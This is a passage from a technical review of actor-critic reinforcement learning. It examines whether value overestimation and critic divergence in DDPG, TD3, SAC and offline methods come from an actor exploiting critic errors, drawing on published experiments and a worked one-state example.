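The re-tuned version had an actor learning rate ten times as high, target networks that moved five times as fast, and batches of 100 transitions instead of 64. It also dropped a penalty on large critic weights, stopped normalising the observations, used simpler exploration noise, and passed the action into the critic's first layer instead of its second. Because all of these changed together, the comparison doesn't show which ones caused the gap. The score on HalfCheetah more than doubled, even though a faster actor and faster targets might be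 expected to strengthen the loop.

The highest average return can't register a later fall. The paper also gives the average over the last ten evaluations, and the two can be compared (Ant is a four-legged robot):

| Task | Baselines, highest | Baselines, last ten | Re-tuned, highest | Re-tuned, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,306 | 3,163 | 8,577 | 8,401 |
| Hopper | 2,020 | 1,732 | 1,860 | 1,062 |
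| Walker2d | 1,844 | 1,521 | 3,098 | 2,362 |
| Ant | 1,005 | 816 | 889 | 564 |

The re-tuned DDPG finished 43% below its best on Hopper, 37% below on Ant and 24% below on Walker2d, but only 2% below on HalfCheetah. Some gap is normal, because the highest of many noisy evaluations is always partly luck, but TD3's gap was at most 7% on all four tasks. This suggests that DDPG did lose performance it had gained. The figures are averages over ten runs, so they don't show whether a few runs collapsed or all declined a little.

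Hopper and Walker2d are also the tasks on which Fujimoto and colleagues plotted DDPG's overestimation. They didn't plot it for HalfCheetah, so we can't check whether DDPG kept its performance on that task because its critic was more accurate.

### Code, tasks and random seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of DDPG using the same hyperparameters. With actor layers of 400 and 300 units, their HalfCheetah returns, averaged over five runs, were 5,579, 2,845 and 850. Implementation details that publications often leave out could therefore change the return more than sixfold.

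DDPG's ranking also depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, it had the highest average of the four algorithms tested, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. On Hopper, it had the lowest average, 1,632, while trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, averaged 2,965.

Henderson and colleagues attribute the poor Hopper result partly to exploration noise. Hopper falls easily, and a fall ends the episode, so a noisy action can cause a sudden failure and make values hard to learn. They also found that DDPG agents learned only to stay upright until the time limit, which earns a survival bonus at every step. Such an agent has a low return even though its training hasn't collapsed.

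Random seeds, which set the initial weights and the noise, also affect the results. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) took ten runs of a tuned DDPG that differed only in their seed, split them at random into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the paper concludes that even careful tuning couldn't produce stable results.

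Such large differences between seeds are weak evidence that the actor and critic are compounding each other's errors, because TRPO varied a great deal too. When Islam and colleagues divided ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah in the same way, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). TRPO doesn't train a Q-function, so its policy can't learn to favour actions that a Q-function overrates.

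DDPG's performance also depends on the scale of the rewards, even though multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Earlier papers had recommended a factor of 0.1, but Islam and colleagues got much higher HalfCheetah returns with no scaling. Henderson and colleagues found that factors below 0.01 could stop DDPG from learning on the same task, and that normalising the network's layers changed the effect. The likely cause is how networks train on targets of different sizes.

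Comparisons between DDPG and its successors have all of these problems. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an attempt to reproduce the original SAC results on HalfCheetah. Keeping only the best 5 of 30 seeds for each algorithm brought the results closer to the published ones. The study also found that the SAC paper had understated DDPG's performance. With settings tuned for HalfCheetah, DDPG was competitive with SAC over 30 runs and probably better. DDPG's low scores in older comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how often its critic failed.

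### Sudden falls and runs that never improve

Returns still fall suddenly with later algorithms. *Constant in an Ever-Changing World* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) plots single runs of four algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks: TD3, SAC, QMD3 (which trains four critics and uses a middle estimate) and REDQ (which trains ten critics). All four made one update per environment step. On every task except HalfCheetah, the returns swung widely, and some runs dropped from near the top score to near zero.

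Wu and colleagues explain these drops as a vicious circle in which a worse actor harms the critic and a worse critic harms the actor. They report no value estimates, and all four algorithms include measures against overestimation, so the drops could have happened without it. A small change in a robot's movements can also make it fall over and lose most of an episode's reward.

To keep the actor and critic from compounding each other's errors, the method stores the best actor found so far and uses it to choose some of the next actions in the critic's targets. The average drop from an earlier peak shrank in all 20 combinations of algorithm and task. Part of this improvement may be automatic, since the method outputs the stored actor, which changes only when another actor scores higher. The method also did fairly well when the stored actor was not used in the critic's targets. The experiment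 is therefore better evidence that keeping a good actor helps than that the actor and critic compound each other's errors.

Other runs never improve. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied a DDPG-type agent that learns from camera images. They trained it 40 times on each of five tasks chosen for their high variance. In a walking-robot task, several runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of these still had not after 1,000. The other runs gave fairly similar results, so these few failures accounted for most of the variance.

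The initial weights and first experiences didn't explain the failures. Pairs of runs that shared both, but differed in later randomness, had almost uncorrelated scores. Starting with an image-processing network from a successful run didn't reduce the variance either.

The actor's output better explained the failed runs. The agent passes it through the function $\tanh$, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1. The slope of $\tanh(x)$ is $1-\tanh^2(x)$, so at an output of 0.99 it is only about 0.02. Any gradient from the critic is multiplied by this slope before it reaches the actor's weights, so the actor hardly changes. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and most left it.

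Bjorck and colleagues then rescaled the actor's last hidden layer to a fixed length, which prevents very large outputs. The standard deviation of the return between walking runs fell from 350 to 8, and the average rose from 769 to 957. Rescaling the critic's last hidden layer as well raised the average return over the five tasks from 478 to 568, which suggests that the critics were unstable too.

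The extreme actions are consistent with an actor that keeps following errors in the critic's gradient. But the experiment didn't test whether the critic overrated those actions, and large outputs can also arise from the actor's own weights. The runs don't count as performance collapse, because their returns never rose.

### Exploding values at high update ratios

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent data. It covers 612 runs of SAC and TD3, some of which repeat or extend others, on five MuJoCo tasks at update-to-data (UTD) ratios from 2 to 16. The networks had no normalisation and two hidden layers of 2,048 units each, rather than the 256 standard for SAC. This was a stress test, meant to make divergence common enough to study seed by seed.

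They stopped a run when the critic's loss passed $10^8$, when the average absolute value of its estimates, written $|Q|$, passed $10^6$, or when either stopped being a finite number. The loss limit came first in 155 of the 157 stopped runs. At that point $|Q|$ was usually a few hundred thousand. For SAC, the numbers of runs stopped within 30,000 environment steps were:

| Task | UTD 2 | UTD 4 | UTD 8 | UTD 16 |
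|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 |
| Walker2d | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Ant | 0 of 6 | 0 of 32 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Hopper | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

At a ratio of 4, longer training changed the results. By 80,000 steps, the researchers had stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs. Most of the remaining 33 Walker2d runs were also unstable. Their median final $|Q|$ was about 104,000, and $|Q|$ was still rising in 30 of them.

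The median best episode return in the Walker2d runs was 449, so estimates in the hundreds of thousands were clearly wrong. But they aren't direct evidence of overestimation, because an absolute value doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, and Bu and colleagues didn't compare estimates with rollouts.

Rapid growth does not always continue, either. They extended eight of the Ant runs to 200,000 steps. Four had crossed the loss limit before step 80,000. In the other four, $|Q|$ peaked at values between 8,000 and 70,000 and later fell to a few hundred, although in three it was rising again at the end. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw similar recoveries in Atari games. Some of the stopped runs might have recovered too, but the stopping rule makes it impossible to know.

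#### Early signs of failure

Runs with identical settings crossed the limit at very different times, but their first 15,000 steps predicted the order fairly well. Bu and colleagues measured how fast the logarithm of $|Q|$ rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000. Among pairs of runs whose order of failure they could determine, the run with faster early growth failed first in 78% of cases on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, compared with 50% expected by chance. At step 15,000, the runs that later failed were still far from the limit. Their $|Q|$ typically grew another 122-fold on Walker2d and 389-fold on Ant before the runs stopped.

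The share of inactive units, which output zero for every input in a test batch, predicted failure no better than chance. This result bears on a popular explanation for trouble at high update ratios, that networks lose their ability to learn as units go inactive. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were inactive at every ratio, but no run crossed a limit. At a ratio of 16, $|Q|$ stayed in the hundreds and the return was still rising at step 60,000.

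The number of independent directions that the critic's last hidden layer used did predict failure. In the failing runs, this number declined after learning began. On Walker2d, the decline predicted failure about as well as early growth did, and on Ant it did nearly as well. The decline began at roughly the same time as the rapid growth in $|Q|$, so the data don't show whether one caused the other.

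In all 72 stopped runs whose growth Bu and colleagues examined, $|Q|$ grew by a shrinking percentage before reaching the limit. In the one-state example the percentage rose, as the moving actor raised the multiplier from round to round. The difference doesn't rule out the loop, because the example let the critic fit each label completely, while the critics in these runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient step. Yue and colleagues predicted that percentage growth would slow in diverging critics trained with Adam on fixed data.

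#### Exploding values without collapsing returns

Few of the Walker2d runs at a ratio of 4 collapsed. Bu and colleagues counted a run as collapsed when its average return over the last 10,000 steps was less than half its best average over any period of that length. Only 1 of 64 runs met this definition, although 31 had crossed the loss limit. With 4,000-step periods, 8 runs met it, and 7 of those had never crossed the limit. The runs that crossed the limit reached slightly higher returns than the rest (a median best of 486, against 424).

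So a critic's values can explode while its agent still performs as well as it ever did. One reason may be that the actor uses only the critic's slope, which can still point towards better actions when the values are wildly wrong. Each run ended at the limit, and the return might have collapsed soon after if training had continued. These agents also had little performance to lose, since their returns were low for Walker2d and no Ant run at this ratio had a positive return within 80,000 steps.

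The collapse that most resembles the usual account happened in a run that never crossed a limit. Bu and colleagues extended four HalfCheetah runs, all with a ratio of 16, until they reached 200,000 steps. In three, $|Q|$ never rose above 306, and the runs finished at or near their best returns. In the fourth, $|Q|$ reached 6,240 and the return fell from a best of 932 to −355. One run isn't enough to tell which change caused the other.

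#### Algorithm, normalisation and network size

TD3 was more stable than SAC in these tests. None of its 32 runs on Walker2d and Ant at ratios of 4 and 8 crossed a limit, though some Walker2d runs did at a ratio of 16. TD3's delayed actor updates might weaken the loop, but the two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

To try to prevent the explosions, Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation (LayerNorm) to the critic. For every input, LayerNorm rescales the activity in each hidden layer to a standard mean and spread. They trained 32 pairs of SAC agents on Walker2d at a ratio of 4. The agents in each pair had the same seed, but only one used LayerNorm. None of the agents with LayerNorm crossed a limit, compared with 17 of the 32 without it. The median of the highest $|Q|$ in each run fell from 182,000 to 5,190.

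However, the agents with LayerNorm performed worse. In the 15 pairs where neither agent crossed a limit, their median return near the end of training was 85, compared with 252 for the agents with plain critics. Smaller value estimates didn't come with a better policy, at least within 80,000 steps. LayerNorm also kept nearly all units active and the last layer's variety high, so the experiment doesn't show which of these effects prevented the explosions.

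With networks of standard size, the values did not explode in the one case tested. Bu and colleagues ran SAC 24 times on Walker2d at a ratio of 16, with 256 units per layer and batches of 256. No run crossed a limit in 40,000 steps, and the highest $|Q|$ was about 2,290. All ten runs with the wide networks had crossed one within 30,000 steps. A high update ratio alone was therefore not enough to make the values explode. But Bu and colleagues reduced the actor, the critic and the batch size together, so their separate effects are unknown, and longer runs or other tasks might still diverge.

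Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each critic update, was less effective. At a ratio of 16, Walker2d and Ant runs with clipping still crossed the limits. The Walker2d runs crossed them between steps 10,500 and 18,200 under the stricter clipping setting, and between steps 9,100 and 17,200 without clipping.

None of these experiments isolates the actor's effect. Bu and colleagues didn't train a critic alongside a frozen actor, and raising the update ratio in their SAC runs increased the number of updates to both networks. The LayerNorm comparison changed only the critic, but LayerNorm could suppress the critic's growth whether or not that growth depended on a changing actor.

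## Telling the loop apart from the error about a fixed policy

To measure how much a learning actor adds to a critic's error, an experimenter has to train the same critic twice on the same data, once with an actor that keeps learning and once with one whose weights are frozen. Any error with the frozen actor is fixed-policy error, so only the extra error with the learning actor can come from the loop.

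The result depends on which policy the experimenter freezes. In the one-state example, the learning actor moved from 0 to 0.379 in 20 rounds, and the critic's weight rose from 10 to 48. If the actor is frozen at 0, where it started, the weight stays at 10, and the loop seems to account for the whole error. This comparison measures how much error comes from letting the actor move at all. If the actor is instead frozen at 0.379, where it ended, the weight reaches about 1,060 in 20 rounds, and the loop seems to have kept the error down. Here the experiment measures how hard the final policy is to evaluate, however the actor got there.

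### Hopper with a frozen and a learning actor

Fujimoto and colleagues compared a fixed policy with a learning one on the one-legged Hopper, using three values of τ, which sets how fast the target networks follow the live ones. At τ = 1 the two are always equal, so there are effectively no target networks. At τ = 0.1 a target network closes half the distance to a fixed live network in about 7 updates, and at τ = 0.01 in about 69. In each case the researchers plotted the critic's average estimate for one randomly selected state.

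With the fixed policy, the estimates converged in much the same way at all three target update speeds, though they were more volatile at τ = 1. With the learning policy, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge wildly. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the divergence came from updating the policy with a noisy value estimate, so they updated TD3's actor less often than its critics.

The experiment shows that fast-moving targets alone are not enough to make a critic diverge on this task. But it tracks only one state in one environment, and even the slowest target speed tested was faster than DDPG's τ of 0.001 or TD3's 0.005, so the wild divergence occurred under settings that neither algorithm normally uses. Some rise in the estimate is also legitimate when the policy learns, because a better policy has a higher true value.

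Raising τ from 0.01 to 1 also changes more when the actor is learning. A frozen actor and its copy are identical, so τ affects only the critic's copy. When the actor is learning, τ also determines how soon its latest actions enter the critic's targets.

If each policy fills its own replay buffer, the frozen policy's buffer is soon full of its own actions, which is the easiest case for a critic. A learning policy's buffer always contains many actions from older policies. A clean comparison would require training both critics on the same transitions.

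Even then, a learning actor changes the critic's labels at every update, whichever way its policy moves. The critic might become unstable because its labels keep changing rather than because the actor shifts toward actions the critic overrates.

### Exploitation or mere movement

A control for this would be an actor that moves as far and as fast as the learning actor without following the critic under test. In the one-state example, we can build one by reversing the sign of the learning actor's recorded path. Where the learning actor moved to 0.010, the mirrored actor moves to −0.010, and after 20 rounds it is at −0.379. The critic's weight falls from 10 to 3.1, and its estimate at the mirrored actor's action ends at 1.9, far below the true value of 10. The same amount of movement produces an underestimate, so the direction of the movement caused the learning actor's overestimate.

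Deep networks have no such simple mirror image. An experimenter could instead move the actor in random directions by steps of the usual length, or replay the path of an actor that learned from another critic. But the replay can mislead if both critics make the same mistakes. Every critic of the form $w(1+a)$ has the same false slope, so two of them that start with the same weight produce the same path for the actor. Replaying that path would reproduce the growth exactly, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute it to the actor's movement.

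Some evidence suggests that moving targets do little harm by themselves. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, tested Q-learning on eight tasks small enough for them to compute the true values. To isolate the effect of moving targets, they trained on every state-action pair with exact targets and varied how much of each new target they mixed into the old one. In most cases, replacing the old target completely each time gave the fastest learning and the best final performance. Only the two smallest networks, with 4 or 16 units per layer, did slightly better with targets that changed more slowly.

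They also measured how much the training distribution shifted between iterations and found little correlation with the agent's return. In their neural network experiments, values diverged in only 0.9% of cases. But these tasks had no actor, and the tests of moving targets had no missing data, so any overrated action received a correction at the next update. The results don't show how moving targets affect learning when the data have gaps.

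Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney came closer to the missing control in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on Atari games, extending a design that earlier researchers had used with DDPG. In each pair, an active agent played the game. A passive agent started with different weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never chose an action during training. In about 12 of 57 games, the passive network came to strongly overestimate the values of some actions, and the overestimation grew during training.

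Double DQN builds its target in two parts. One network picks the next action, and a slower copy supplies that action's value. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced either part, or both, with the active agent's networks:

| Network that picks the next action | Network that values it | Passive agent's estimates, compared with the active agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Much higher |
| Passive | Active | About the same |
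| Active | Passive | Lower |
| Active | Active | About the same |

In the variant where the active network picks the actions for the bootstrap targets and the passive network estimates their values, the chosen actions still change as the active network learns, and the passive network still trains on its own estimates. But the passive network no longer selects the actions it rates highest. Its overestimation disappeared and even became underestimation. This suggests that moving targets aren't enough to produce overestimation, and that a network has to bootstrap on actions chosen because it rates them highly.

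The experiment isn't a perfect control, because the active agent also takes the actions it picks. The data cover those actions better, so the swap removes much of the missing-data problem along with the selection. Ostrovski and colleagues also compared the passive network's estimates with the active network's rather than with returns, so the comparison wouldn't reveal an error common to both. Finally, these agents pick the best of a few discrete actions, whereas a DDPG actor follows the critic's gradient.

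Even without the overestimation, the passive agents played much worse than the active ones in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues also froze a trained agent, let it keep generating data, and trained a copy of its network to predict the frozen policy's returns by ordinary regression, without bootstrapping. The copy's prediction error on the recorded behaviour fell, but its performance collapsed when it chose actions using its own predictions.

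The frozen policy rarely took most of the available actions, and the copy's predictions for those actions were often badly wrong and sometimes too high. A critic can therefore fit a frozen policy's data well and still be unreliable for the actions an actor would try next. This fixed-policy error can ruin an agent's performance the first time the agent acts on it.

### Bellman errors as an extra reward

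Brandfonbrener and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in continuous control, with agents that learn from fixed datasets. Their one-step method, which trains one critic for the data-collecting policy and one actor against that critic, is the simplest of three training schedules they compared:

- *One-step* training makes 2 million critic updates and then 100,000 actor updates.
- *Multi-step* training runs five rounds. Each round makes 20,000 actor updates and then 200,000 critic updates to evaluate the new policy.
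- *Iterative* training, the usual actor-critic method, alternates in small steps, with two critic updates for each actor update.

The multi-step and iterative schedules start from the same critic as the one-step schedule and from a policy that imitates the data. Each of the three makes 100,000 actor updates in total, and a penalty discourages the actor from moving far from the data. Only the one-step schedule avoids evaluating any policy other than the one that collected the data.

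Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain what goes wrong in the other two with the false reward $\varepsilon$, the TD error with its sign reversed. Since TD errors add up along the policy's path, the critic's estimate $\hat Q^\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$\hat Q^\pi=Q^\pi+\tilde Q^\pi,\qquad \tilde Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$\tilde Q^\pi$ is the value the policy would have if false rewards were the only rewards.

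Their gridworld with one good state exactly fits their simplifying assumption that $\varepsilon$ depends on the dataset but not on the policy. The grid is 15 by 15, with the good state in the top right corner and noisy bad states in the 29 squares along the left and bottom walls. The agent knows where every move leads and computes values exactly from the average rewards in its data. Its only errors are therefore in those averages, which are the same for every policy.

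The rewards on a bad square average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so a single sample is positive about 31% of the time. Suppose the samples from one bad square average +0.2, so the false reward there is 0.7. At the gridworld's discount factor of 0.9, a policy that stays on that square appears to be worth 2 but is really worth −5, so $\tilde Q$ is 7. For a policy that spends one step in ten there, spread evenly over time, the square adds only about 0.7 of false value.

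A single round of improvement is fairly safe because the data-collecting policy isn't steered toward the false rewards, so its own $\tilde Q$ stays small. After one round, the policy visits the overrated squares more often, and the next critic adds up more false reward along the policy's path. Iterative error exploitation can therefore occur even if the false rewards themselves don't grow.

Neural critics fit the assumption less well, because their TD errors can change with the policy. But the argument by Brandfonbrener and colleagues only requires the errors of successive critics to be strongly correlated. This is likely in multi-step and iterative training, because every critic learns from the same data and each one starts from the previous one's weights.

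The critic's overestimation can grow if the false rewards can. *BRAC+* (2021) gives two conditions under which the critic's estimate for the current policy rises in every round of offline training. The first is that the policy is never at a local maximum of the critic. The second is that each new evaluation raises the estimates at the data's actions, on average, by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$ times the largest change at any action. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. At $D=0.02$, the average rise must exceed a tenth of the largest change.

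These are assumptions about how the critic generalises, and the theorem doesn't show that neural critics meet them. The true value of an improving policy also rises, so a rising estimate isn't always an error. An estimate can also rise in every round and still level off.

### Retraining the critic on independent data

A critic can be wrong about a new policy even if the actor has never exploited its errors, because the data contain few examples of what that policy does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this problem *distribution shift*. It would remain even if we trained a new critic for each new policy, using fresh data from the policy that collected the original data.

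Distribution shift can be severe. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) examined policy evaluation with features taken from networks already trained on the same task, which should make evaluation easier. Errors still grew substantially unless the data came from a policy extremely similar to the one being evaluated.

To separate distribution shift from iterative error exploitation, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had two critics evaluate the same policy. They ran iterative training on halfcheetah-medium, a dataset collected by a partly trained policy, and saved the actor every 5,000 updates. For each saved actor, they trained a second critic from scratch for a million updates on 1,000 new trajectories. A policy that imitated the original collector generated these trajectories, so the new critic had as much data as the old one but a different sample.

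They then took 1,000 state-action pairs from the original dataset, ran three rollouts of the saved actor from each, and compared the returns with both critics' estimates. The critic trained alongside the actor overestimated the returns. The new critic didn't have this bias, although its squared error was larger for policies further from the data and generally increased as the actor trained.

The two measurements can disagree because squared error ignores the sign. Errors of +20 and −20 average zero, but their mean square is 400. Distribution shift can widen the spread of a critic's errors without pushing them upwards. An actor that learns to choose actions its critic overestimates makes that critic's errors positive on average, while an independent critic makes different mistakes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this with supervised learning, where a model's error is lower on its training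 data than on new data.

Both critics evaluated the same policies, so the policies' distance from the data can't explain why only one overestimated. This makes the control stronger evidence for exploitation than the Hopper experiment, where the two cases had different policies.

However, the new critic had both different data and different initial weights from the old one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues blame both the reuse of data and starting each critic from the previous one's weights. A third critic, trained from scratch on the old data, would show how much each contributes. The test pairs also came from the old dataset, so the old critic had trained on them and the new one hadn't. The published comparison of overestimation covers only one dataset.

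An independent critic also can't reveal errors that every critic of its kind makes. If the actor in the one-state example can't go above 0.05, the critic settles at an estimate of 19.1, although the true value is 10. A new critic trained on new data at $a=0$ would settle at the same estimate, so the control would show two equally biased critics. The experimenter might then conclude that the actor exploited nothing, even though it had followed a false slope in the critic's estimates. The lack of bias on halfcheetah-medium suggests that the errors there came mostly from the particular dataset or training history. The result could be different on a task where all critics extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

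### One round of improvement or many

If exploitation matters for performance, one-step training should do better when the critic's errors are large. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested all three schedules on nine datasets from D4RL, a benchmark for offline training, with ten random seeds per result. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
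|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper-medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| walker2d-random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| hopper-random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

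One-step training won clearly on all three medium datasets. On hopper-medium its lead was about 29 points, with standard errors below 1.5 for every schedule. Results were mixed on the medium-expert datasets, which add data from an expert. All the scores were low on data from random actions, but iterative training scored more than twice as much as one-step training on HalfCheetah, and multi-step training was best on Hopper.

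For each schedule, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six strengths of the penalty and kept the one that worked best in the simulator, so the table shows iterative training at its best setting. With weaker penalties, iterative training often began to learn and then its performance collapsed. With strong penalties, all three schedules performed about equally, because the actor could hardly move away from the behavior in the data. One-step training usually worked best with a weaker penalty than the other schedules did, so it could change the policy more in its single round.

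*A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that one-step training produces the same policy as a multi-step method that penalises the critic's estimates, at one particular penalty strength. The proof assumes that the critic trains with a cross-entropy loss instead of the usual squared error. Where the result applies, a strong enough penalty removes both the benefit and the risk of further rounds.

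One-step training avoids both exploitation and distribution shift while the critic learns, so the scores don't distinguish between the two. The same limitation applies to the Atari results of Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*. They trained a critic on the actions recorded in the data and let the agent pick the highest-rated action only when it played. They compared this with Double DQN, which uses its own estimates to pick the action in every training target.

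Double DQN overestimated severely when trained on small parts of the data. The one-step critic overestimated far less at every dataset size, and its agent scored considerably higher on small datasets. On the full data, the two agents' median scores were similar even though Double DQN still overestimated more. Apparently, either much of Double DQN's overestimation didn't change which action looked best, or its extra rounds of improvement made up for the damage.

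#### Spreading signal and spreading error

Further rounds of improvement can help because a one-step critic estimates value as if the agent will return to the data-collecting policy after its next action. Suppose a reward of 10 lies behind two more choices after the current one, and the data-collecting policy gets each one right one time in five. Without discounting, the critic values the first step towards the reward at $10\times0.2\times0.2=0.4$. If another action is worth nothing but the critic estimates its value at 1, the agent chooses that action and misses the reward.

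A second round corrects this. The improved policy already makes the two later choices correctly, because the reward is easier to distinguish when it is closer. The next critic therefore values the first step at 10, and an error of 1 elsewhere no longer matters.

Now suppose the 10 is a false reward caused by an error in the data, and the alternative is really worth 1. The one-step agent compares 0.4 with 1 and correctly takes the alternative. After the second round, it compares 10 with 1 and goes after a reward that doesn't exist. Each round carries distant rewards, real or false, back to earlier choices at closer to full strength.

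More rounds are therefore likely to help when the data cover the task well enough to keep false rewards small, and when the data-collecting policy is too poor to show how good a distant reward is. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a second version of their gridworld. In the original, the data-collecting policy took the best available move a fifth of the time. In the second version, it instead heads down and left, away from the good state, that often. The agent then has more samples from the noisy squares, and multi-step training does far better than one-step training.

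They also mixed the random and medium datasets for HalfCheetah in seven different proportions. A small share of medium data was enough for one-step training to overtake iterative training. But adding medium data both improves the data-collecting policy and leaves fewer random actions to cover the alternatives, and the test doesn't show which of these changes caused the reversal.

### More actor steps with the same value learning

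*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) revisits one-step improvement. It keeps each base algorithm's value-learning procedure and divides the actor's improvement into several smaller steps. This differs from the earlier comparison, where multi-step training learns a new critic for each new policy.

The main experiments use TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that keeps the actor close to the actions in a dataset. A setting $T$ determines how strongly the actor follows the critic instead of the data. With four steps, four actors train together, each with a quarter of the total $T$. The first stays close to the data, and each later one stays close to the actor before it. Only the last actor acts in the environment, and only the first supplies actions for the critic's targets.

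The first actor and the critic therefore train exactly as they would in ordinary TD3+BC at $T/4$. The later actors can move towards overrated actions, but the critic never bootstraps on their actions.

On nine D4RL datasets, both versions did well at low $T$. For $T$ between 2.5 and 10, TD3+BC fell to an average of 41.9, while the four-actor version averaged 79.9. The first of the four actors accounted for most of this advantage, averaging 70.4 in the same runs. The later actors added about 9 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 24. For $T$ from 12 to 20, they added nothing on average.

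The large gain thus came mainly from the more cautious actor that supplied the critic's targets. That fits the loop, since bootstrapping on actions close to the data gives the critic less opportunity to train on its own errors. In a separate test with a shared critic, the targets changed less when this actor's choice replaced the next action in the data than when the TD3+BC actor's choice did, with a median reduction of 38%. But Choi and colleagues didn't establish that the resulting critic was more accurate, and a more cautious actor can also score better just by imitating good data more closely.

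They also ran a version in which every later actor stayed close to the first actor, instead of to the previous actor as in the chain. On average this version did about as well as the chain, although the difference ranged from the chain scoring 25 points higher on hopper-medium to 33 points lower on halfcheetah-expert. The overall improvement therefore can't come only from moving the reference point at each step.

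In another set of experiments, the critic came from implicit Q-learning (IQL), whose value targets use only actions in the dataset. The actors can't affect this critic, so only the number of actor steps varies within each set of runs. More steps improved the return on one Hopper dataset at moderate $T$. On the expert datasets for Hopper and HalfCheetah, the one-step actor still performed well at $T=1.5$, while the longer chains collapsed.

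Feedback from actor to critic could not have caused those collapses. The later actors may have exploited errors that were already in the critic, or they may just have moved too far from the narrow range of actions that keeps an expert robot running. Choi and colleagues measured returns in these runs but didn't compare the critic's estimates with them, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

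## Whether fresh data breaks the loop

An online agent that favours an action its critic overrates soon tries that action, and the low rewards enter the replay buffer. The critic then lowers its estimate and the actor shifts to other actions, which could break the loop.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that overrating an unfamiliar action can help an agent that collects its own data, because it makes the agent explore. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say in a footnote that fresh data prevents iterative error exploitation in online training, though all their experiments were offline. Yet DDPG overestimated values on Hopper and Walker2d while training online and collecting a new transition at every step.

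In iterative error exploitation, the actor exploits the same errors repeatedly, which is possible offline because the dataset never changes. An online agent can correct every error it exploits and still overestimate values if the actor keeps finding new errors. Suppose that in every 1,000 steps the actor finds new errors that add 2 to the overestimation, while new data remove a tenth of the total. The overestimation then rises towards 20 and levels off, because a tenth of 20 is 2, the same amount that the new errors add.

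### The one-state example with mixed data

In the one-state example, every action is worth 10 and the critic estimates $Q(a)=w(1+a)$. So far the data have contained only action 0. Suppose now that a share $p$ of the data comes from the actor's own action $x$, and the rest from action 0.

With only one state, every data point has the same label, $1+0.9\,w(1+x)$. The critic can't output the same value at two different actions (unless $w$ is zero), so it has to compromise. Minimising the squared error gives

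$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{1+px}{1-p+p(1+x)^2}\,\bigl[1+0.9(1+x)\,w_{\text{old}}\bigr]$$

If all the data come from the actor's action, $p=1$ and the fraction becomes $1/(1+x)$. The estimate at that action is then 1 plus 0.9 times the previous estimate, so it settles at 10 whichever action that is.

With an actor fixed at 0.5, each round multiplies the old weight by $1.35(1+0.5p)/(1+1.25p)$. The critic is stable if this is below 1:

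$$1.35+0.675p<1+1.25p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{0.35}{0.575}\approx0.61$$

With an actor fixed at 0.2, the condition is $1.08+0.216p<1+0.44p$, so $p$ must be above $0.08/0.224$, or about 0.36. A stable critic can still be badly wrong:

| Share of data at the actor's action | Final estimate, actor at 0.2 | Final estimate, actor at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| 80% | 14.0 | 19.1 |
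| 50% | 41.3 | grows without bound |
| 20% | grows without bound | grows without bound |

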